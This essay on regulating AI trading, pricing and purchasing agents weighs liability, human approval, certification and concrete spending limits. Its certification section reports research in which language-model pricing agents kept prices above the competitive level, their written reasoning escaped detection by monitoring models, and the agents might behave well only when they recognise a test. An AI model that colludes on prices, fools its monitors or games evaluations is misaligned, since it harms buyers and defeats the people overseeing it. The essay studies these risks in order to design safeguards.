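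Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which the broker wrote for employees testing its agent before launch, also made them responsible for any market manipulation by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". A contract can settle whether a broker or its customer pays, but it doesn't determine whom a regulator will charge. US securities law also voids any clause in which a customer waives a broker's legal duties.

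Those duties are less clear when the customer brings the agent. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress writing with five colleagues, asked the SEC whether using an outside agent changes the broker's obligations and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They wanted answers by 31 July, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August.

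SEC Chairman Atkins has rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. This principle works for a fund manager who uses an agent to invest clients' money. In a retail account, however, a developer trains the model, the customer connects it and the broker executes the trades, so each could claim somebody else deployed it.

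FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when a broker uses AI, according to Ruppert in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. In its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA also suggested that agents have narrow access to a firm's systems and no access to trading, payments or account changes, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. This suggestion seems to concern brokers' own agents, and it is much stricter than what several brokers now allow their customers' agents to do.

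British regulators are also keeping two existing regimes unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. One makes named executives accountable for their part of a firm, and the other requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the FCA expects AI systems to start and complete transactions within limits that customers have agreed.

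Outside finance, the law binds people to deals their software makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had given wrong information about a refund. A supplier can therefore usually hold a company to an order that its agent placed by mistake, unless the supplier had reason to notice the mistake.

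*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that new liability rules will probably be necessary and raises the possibility of letting people sue an agent in its own name. Such a lawsuit would help a supplier only if the agent had its own money.

### Approval by a person

It seems sensible to have a person approve every consequential action, since the deployer will usually pay for any losses. This reasoning depends on agents misjudging which actions they can't undo, and on people catching those mistakes.

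Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift was one such misjudgment. Ordinary code could have held the transfer, but a person would still have had to decide whether to release it. Such code also catches only the kinds of action its programmer anticipated, and few programmers would have thought to block the contract for January onions that Anthropic's staff had to stop.

Whether people catch mistakes depends on how much they have to read. Robinhood's testers could schedule an automated task as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal US trading day. If each run proposed one trade and a person took 30 seconds to approve it, the day's approvals would take more than three hours.

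Habit may be a bigger problem than time for a person who approves requests. If they see 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a bad one arrives about every 25 days, so approving a request without reading it is almost always the right answer. If code could clear 95% of the requests without letting a bad one through, the person would see two a day and one in 50 would be wrong, which would give them much more reason to keep reading.

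A deployer can also measure how well approval works by slipping a bad order into the queue each week and counting how many the approver stops. Airport X-ray systems similarly insert fake weapons into some images to test the attention of security staff.

A deployer learns little about an agent by approving its first few trades. Interactive Brokers requires at least ten approved trades before a client's agent can submit orders on its own. If one trade in 100 is bad, there is a 90% chance that the first ten will all be fine.

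### Permission from outside

The argument for outside permission is that deployers will set the limits too loosely because harm to buyers doesn't appear as a loss in their accounts, so somebody else should check the agent first. Even an owner who reads each request carefully has no reason to reject high prices if they profit from them.

Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, make this argument for agents that reason in writing before they act. They put two copies of a small DeepSeek-based model in the market used in the Q-learning and GPT-4 experiments, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93. They ran each version 20 times, for 300 periods each time.

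| Instruction or change | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximize profit, knowing that behavior will be monitored | $1.62 | 28% |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Maximize profit, with the model's internal activity altered | $1.49 | 1% |

Telling the agents not to collude made customers pay more and sellers earn less. Altering the model's internal activity, a method called steering, could push prices close to the competitive level or well above it. None of the seven language models that then read the agents' written reasoning could detect the change in pricing. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither the owner's prompt nor the agent's reasoning is reliable evidence of collusion, so an authority should test what agents charge.

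Telling a model not to collude may fail only with weak models, since the instruction worked better when the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4. They also measure collusion by profit, which doesn't distinguish it from a failure to notice that a lower price would earn more. The results are therefore stronger evidence for testing prices than for calling the behavior collusion.

Someone who thinks existing duties suffice could answer that courts have long inferred agreements from economic evidence, and that Atkins's principle already makes firms responsible for their tools. Riemer and colleagues reply that competition law depends on evidence of an agreement or intent, which these agents don't leave. They are right about high prices that nobody agreed on. But a certificate would add little protection against many other harms, because existing rules already cover them. For example, brokers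 must block orders beyond a customer's credit limit, and a company is liable for misleading a supplier.

Certification also assumes that a test can predict how an agent will behave in a real market. Riemer and colleagues want secret tests that change often, a wide range of rivals, and a certificate that lapses if the owner changes the prompt. They worry that an agent might recognize the test and price competitively only while being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

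A fixed prompt may not be enough either. Bichler and colleagues found that agents using the same model set very different prices, and they warn that an audit has to cover choices such as what data the agent receives, as well as the prompt and the model. A shop that adjusts its set-up every week would then need a new certificate each week, unless the certifier allowed small changes.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes admitting agents to a market only if they hold certificates, with periodic retesting. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) puts more weight on changing the market's rules, and notes that the first live agent marketplaces both test agents and limit how often they can act. Such limits have the advantage that nobody has to predict what an agent will do.

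The evidence justifies testing pricing agents in markets with few sellers. It does not justify licensing every agent that buys flour.

### A private investor's $10,000

Suppose an investor has $10,000 and wants an agent to trade US shares with it.

| Limit | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No borrowing or short selling | Evidence: liquidations caused most of the money lost on losing trades in the leveraged fleet |
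| $500 in the agent's account, with no automatic top-ups | Evidence for starting small, judgment for the amount |
| 60 orders of up to $100 each, then a review | Arithmetic for the number of orders, judgment for their size |
| A person approves the first five orders | Judgment |

In *Prediction Arena*, where agents couldn't borrow, the average $10,000 account lost about $2,400 in 57 days. At that rate, a $500 account would lose about $120. The investor keeps the other $9,500 in an account where the agent can't trade. A fault that affects one order in 20 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 orders.

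The investor shouldn't rely on stop orders, because the agent could cancel them. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that cancels open orders. Limits that the platform enforces are better. For example, Coinbase lets customers cap trade size and total spending, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*.

Having the investor approve every order would add little protection, because the investor can sell $100 of a heavily traded share for nearly what it cost. Requiring outside permission isn't worthwhile either, because orders this small hardly affect anyone else. The broker, unlike the investor, can see if thousands of agents start buying the same share.

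Sixty orders without a fault would show that the software probably works, but almost nothing about whether the agent can choose shares well, so they would not be a good reason to give it the other $9,500.

### A retailer that sees its rivals' prices

A loss budget won't protect a retailer's customers from high prices, so a pricing agent needs other limits.

| Limit | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A price floor and ceiling in the software | Evidence that an instruction may fail, judgment for the figures |
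| No raw history of rivals' prices for the language model | Evidence from simulations |
| Random price changes that don't shrink over time | Theory |
| Regular checks of margins for at least two years | Field evidence for the delay, judgment for the schedule |

Hiding rivals' prices completely could backfire, as it did for the two phone-game firms. To avoid this, a deployer could let ordinary software use rivals' current prices to estimate demand, and show the language model only a summary of the shop's own results. Some evidence supports each part of this approach, but the suggestion to combine them is a judgment.

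The margin checks have to continue for a long time because margins at German petrol stations took about a year to start rising, and a four-week trial would have missed the increase. The retailer should also repeat its sandbox tests after changing the model, the prompt or the data.

A retailer that accepted all these limits might earn less than one that accepted none, so few are likely to adopt them voluntarily. The argument for requiring outside permission is strongest here, but the cost of certification has to be in proportion to the possible harm. Suppose an agent raises the price of a $10 mug by 11.4%, the increase Musolff found on Amazon after sellers adopted resetting rules. If sales don't fall, customers of a shop that sells 1,000 mugs a year pay a total of $1,140 more, which is probably less than a serious test would cost. For a chain that sells a million, the figure is $1.14 million.

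A requirement could therefore apply only to large sellers with few competitors. Musolff found the increase in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, which gives some basis for a cutoff on the number of competitors, but the sales cutoff would be a judgment call.

### A purchasing agent with a company card

A company can work out its agent's monthly spending cap from the loss it is willing to accept:

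spending cap = acceptable loss / share of the price it can't recover

Suppose the company will accept a loss of $1,000 a month. If it can resell unwanted goods for a third of their cost, it loses two-thirds of the price, so the agent's monthly spending cap is $1,500. If suppliers take goods back for a 10% fee, the cap is $10,000. These caps deliberately assume the worst case, in which every order is wrong. The company has to judge what loss is acceptable, but it can use suppliers' terms and its own records to work out how much of the price it would recover. It should set separate caps for goods it can and can't return.

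A person should approve orders from new suppliers, payments in advance, and any commitment longer than a month. Mistakes in these cases are the hardest to undo, and the cases should be few enough that the approver still reads each request. This list is a judgment call. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds the useful principle that permission to compare products should not automatically include permission to pay. An agent could then look for new suppliers without access to a payment card.

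The same paper proposes that an agent's provider be responsible for actions outside the customer's instructions, the opposite of brokers' current terms. A provider that had to pay for unauthorized orders would have a strong reason to prevent them. But customers could write vague instructions and blame the agent afterwards, so the rule would need signed records of what each customer had allowed.

A spending cap doesn't protect suppliers' time. The company could limit the agent to three requests for quotes per purchase, all for goods it intends to buy, and have a person take over after one correction to an order. The Stockholm café placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which suggests that some limit is necessary. Both numbers are guesses, and the company should lower them if suppliers complain.
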